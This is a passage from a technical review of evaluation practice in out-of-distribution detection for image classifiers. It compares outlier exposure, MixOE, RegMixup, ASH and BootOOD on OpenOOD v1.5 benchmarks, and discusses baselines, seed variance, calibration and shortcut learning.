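Training and test outliers can also be very similar without sharing any classes. For the CIFAR tests, OpenOOD v1.5 takes its training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Tiny-ImageNet, one of the near OOD sets, also comes from ImageNet, though from different classes. The table gives averages over three runs:

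| Training | CIFAR-10, near AUROC | CIFAR-10, far AUROC | CIFAR-100, near AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 95.1 | 77.3 |
| MixOE | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.810 | 94.6 | 75.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 94.6 | 76.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848 but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890.

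MixOE's near OOD gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the standard deviation across its three runs, so it could be due to chance. Careless tuning by a rival is unlikely to explain the small gain, because MixOE's lead author also led the benchmark. The result fits earlier evidence that MixOE is most useful when the available outliers are far from the inputs the system has to reject.

### Compare with the right baselines

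A new mixing method should beat three baselines, all using the same network and the same number of training epochs:

- **Plain training with a strong post-hoc score.** A post-hoc score changes how the detector reads a trained network without training it differently. If a better score achieves as much as the new method, there's no reason to retrain the network.
- **Ordinary mixing.** This separates the benefit of synthetic outliers from that of data augmentation. In the MixOE tests, CutMix between known images supplied about half of the near OOD gain.
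- **Outlier exposure with the same outlier set.** If the new method has better outliers, the comparison doesn't show whether mixing helped. A method that uses no real outliers doesn't have to beat this baseline to be useful, but the comparison shows how much a project could gain by collecting some.

OpenOOD v1.5 shows why the post-hoc score matters. It tested several kinds of augmentation with maximum softmax probability and with ASH, a post-hoc method that removes or adjusts many of the network's late-layer activations before computing the score. The figures are AUROCs:

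| Training and score | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, maximum softmax | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| RegMixup, maximum softmax | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.770 | 0.863 |
| AugMix, maximum softmax | 0.835 | 0.907 | 0.775 | 0.867 |
| Plain, ASH | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| RegMixup, ASH | 0.794 | 0.927 | 0.785 | 0.954 |
| AugMix, ASH | 0.829 | 0.947 | 0.822 | 0.961 |

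RegMixup improved on plain training in all four columns with maximum softmax probability, but did worse in three of them with ASH. On far OOD data for ImageNet, RegMixup raised the AUROC by about 0.01, while switching the plain network to ASH raised it by more than 0.10. Comparing the two networks only by maximum softmax probability would miss this larger improvement, which also takes less compute. AugMix, which blends altered versions of a single image, beat plain training in every column with both scores.

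ASH lowered the plain network's near AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.880 to 0.753, and it worked much worse on two vision transformers than on ResNet-50. Researchers should therefore use validation outliers to choose each baseline's score, separately for each network and dataset.

Baseline figures also need checking. In the MixOE results for butterflies, the row for one variant of outlier exposure is an exact copy of the row for cars. It gives the variant a near TNR95 of 49% to 54%, far above MixOE's, yet lists a change of −4.9 points from a baseline of about 33%. Recalculating the differences in a table catches errors like this.

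### Repeat over seeds and class splits

A single training run can be misleading. OpenGAN, which trains a separate network to recognize outliers, averaged a far AUROC of 0.546 on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.155 over three runs. One run could easily have made it look useful or much worse than guessing. The first version of the benchmark reported only one run per method.

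When the unknown classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, the choice of classes also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues measured the following near TNR95 on the three aircraft splits in the MixOE experiments:

| Aircraft split | Plain training (%) | MixOE, pasting (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 24.9 | 6.4 |

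The plain network's result varies by 14 points across splits, which is more than MixOE's gain on any split. Comparing MixOE on the second split with plain training on the first would make MixOE look harmful, even though it improves the result on every split. The comparison should therefore pair the methods split by split and report each gain as well as the average.

### Report accuracy and calibration too

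A method can detect outliers better while classifying known images worse, and a table with only detection results would not show the loss in accuracy. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results above, MixOE raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.007 but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. UDG, another method that trains on outliers, cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

OpenOOD v1.5 reports accuracy but not calibration. AUROC can't show whether a network has become underconfident on known images. If users will see the confidence or another system will act on it, the report should include ECE before and after temperature scaling, measured on unmixed known images. A team that fits a temperature should recompute the detection results, because scaling can change them too.

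### Check for shortcuts

A network that trains on synthetic outliers may learn to recognize marks left by the method that made them. Blending leaves faint double edges and low contrast, and pasting leaves straight edges. A detector that relies on these marks can separate synthetic outliers from known images almost perfectly and still miss real outliers, which don't have these marks.

In *HiMix*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize fakes from one image generator and tested it on eight. During training, they blended real images with generated ones and labelled every blend entirely as fake. This raised the average accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6%. They drew the fake image's share from Beta(0.1, 0.1), so about a third of the blends contain less than 1% of a generated image. Labelling these as fake could plausibly make the detector more likely to mistake real photographs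 for fakes.

As a control, they labelled blends of two real images as fake. They also tried shuffling image patches instead of blending. They set the threshold so that 1% of the real images in GenImage, their main test set, caused false alarms, and then applied it to real images from two other collections:

| Augmentation | False alarms, FaceForensics++ (%) | False alarms, WildRF (%) | Fakes detected, GenImage (%) |
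|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake images blended | 1.13 | 0.75 | 94.76 |
| Two real images blended | 1.41 | 1.07 | 79.56 |
| Patches shuffled | 2.60 | 3.68 | 85.69 |

The small rise in false alarms in the control doesn't rule out that the detector relies on blending marks, although Zhou and colleagues argue that such a detector would have rejected many more real images. The real test images were unmixed, so they contained no blending marks, and a detector that had learned "blended means fake" would have accepted them.

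The rise from 1.13% to 1.41% counts against another worry, that labelling real content as fake makes a detector reject ordinary photographs. But this evidence is also limited, because if the researchers set a new threshold for each detector, that would have offset any general shift towards "fake".

The detector trained on blends of two real images had a detection rate for fakes 15 points lower, even though these blends have the same kind of marks as blends of real and generated images. Blending marks alone therefore can't explain HiMix's performance. We can't rule out that they explain part of it, because the comparison gives no detection rate on this measure for a network trained with neither blending nor patch shuffling.

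A more direct test separates the marks from the content by using four groups of images:

1. ordinary known images;
2. known images with the marks added;
3. real outliers without the marks;
4. real outliers with the marks added.

If the method pastes patches, the second group can contain known images with a patch from another image of the same class. If the method blends images, the group can contain light blends of two images from the same class, or known images with reduced contrast. A person should check that the known class is still clearly visible.

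The most useful comparison is between known images with marks and real outliers without them. A detector that responds to content should still give the known images higher scores. If the AUROC falls below 0.5, the marks influence the score more than the content does. Adding the same marks to some of the known training images, with their labels unchanged, may fix this because the marks would no longer predict whether an image is known.

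### BootOOD as a test case

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make synthetic outliers without an outlier set. They mix the features of two known examples from different classes, as several methods in the previous section do, but they train the network to treat the mixtures differently:

1. Train a classifier until the features of each class form a tight cluster and the clusters lie at similar distances from a common centre.
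2. Mix features from different classes, with λ from Beta(α, α).
3. Train a small extra output to place the mixtures closer to the centre than known examples, at one of several set distances, while the main classifier keeps training on known images.
4. Push the mixtures away from the directions that the classifier associates with known classes.
5. Remove the extra output after training and use an ordinary detection score.

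The method makes deliberate use of the shrinkage that averaging causes, so whether real outliers also have short feature vectors matters a great deal.

Wang and colleagues follow OpenOOD v1.5 in their choice of known classes, outlier sets and network, and they average three seeds. They use no real outliers in training. Their choice of detection score is less convincing. The table gives the near AUROC for three of the five scores they tried, with the plain network from OpenOOD v1.5 for comparison:

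| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| BootOOD, maximum softmax | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| BootOOD, entropy | 0.883 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| BootOOD, feature length | 0.924 | 0.431 | 0.748 |

BootOOD's main results use feature length as the score for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and maximum softmax probability for ImageNet-200. Each is the best of the five scores on the test outliers. Wang and colleagues state that they chose the scores using only known validation images, but known images alone can't show how well a score separates them from outliers. Some of BootOOD's lead may therefore come from picking the best score for each dataset. When both networks use maximum softmax probability, BootOOD's gain over plain training is about 0.01 to 0.02.

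On CIFAR-100, feature length had an AUROC of 0.431, which means that real outliers tended to have longer feature vectors than known images. The network had learned the opposite from mixtures, so the result is also a warning about shortcuts. However, the paper describes a plot for the same dataset in which known images have the longer vectors, with little overlap. The plot and the score can both be right only if they measure length differently.

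The baselines have bigger problems. The next table compares the two papers' near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-10. RotPred trains the network to recognize an image's rotation as well as its class, and LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training.

| Method | AUROC in the BootOOD paper | AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | 0.656 | 0.923 |
| RotPred | 0.866 | 0.927 |
| MixOE | 0.886 | 0.887 |
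| Outlier exposure | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| BootOOD | 0.924 | – |

Low classification accuracy explains the gap for the first two methods. The BootOOD paper reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of only 59.6% for LogitNorm and 80.2% for RotPred, although this network normally reaches about 95%, so these runs evidently failed. With the figures from OpenOOD v1.5, LogitNorm is level with BootOOD and RotPred is slightly ahead, so BootOOD no longer leads the methods that train without outliers.

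BootOOD beats MixOE by 0.038 on CIFAR-10 and 0.041 on ImageNet-200, according to its own paper. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC is 0.831, below the 0.883 that outlier exposure reached in OpenOOD v1.5 with the same type of network and the same outlier sets. This contradicts the paper's claim that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, BootOOD scored 0.893, below the 0.901 of plain training with maximum softmax probability.

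The comparison also lacks a network trained with ordinary mixing. The closest experiment, on CIFAR-100, removed the distance training, and AUROC fell by about 4%. This is evidence that the distance training helps, but it doesn't show whether RegMixup would have done as well.

BootOOD kept accuracy within 0.2 points of plain training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and raised it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. The paper gives no calibration results. A small gain over plain training in near-OOD detection is plausible. Confirming it would require rerunning BootOOD, plain training and RegMixup from the same starting weights for the same number of epochs, and choosing each network's detection score on separate validation outliers.
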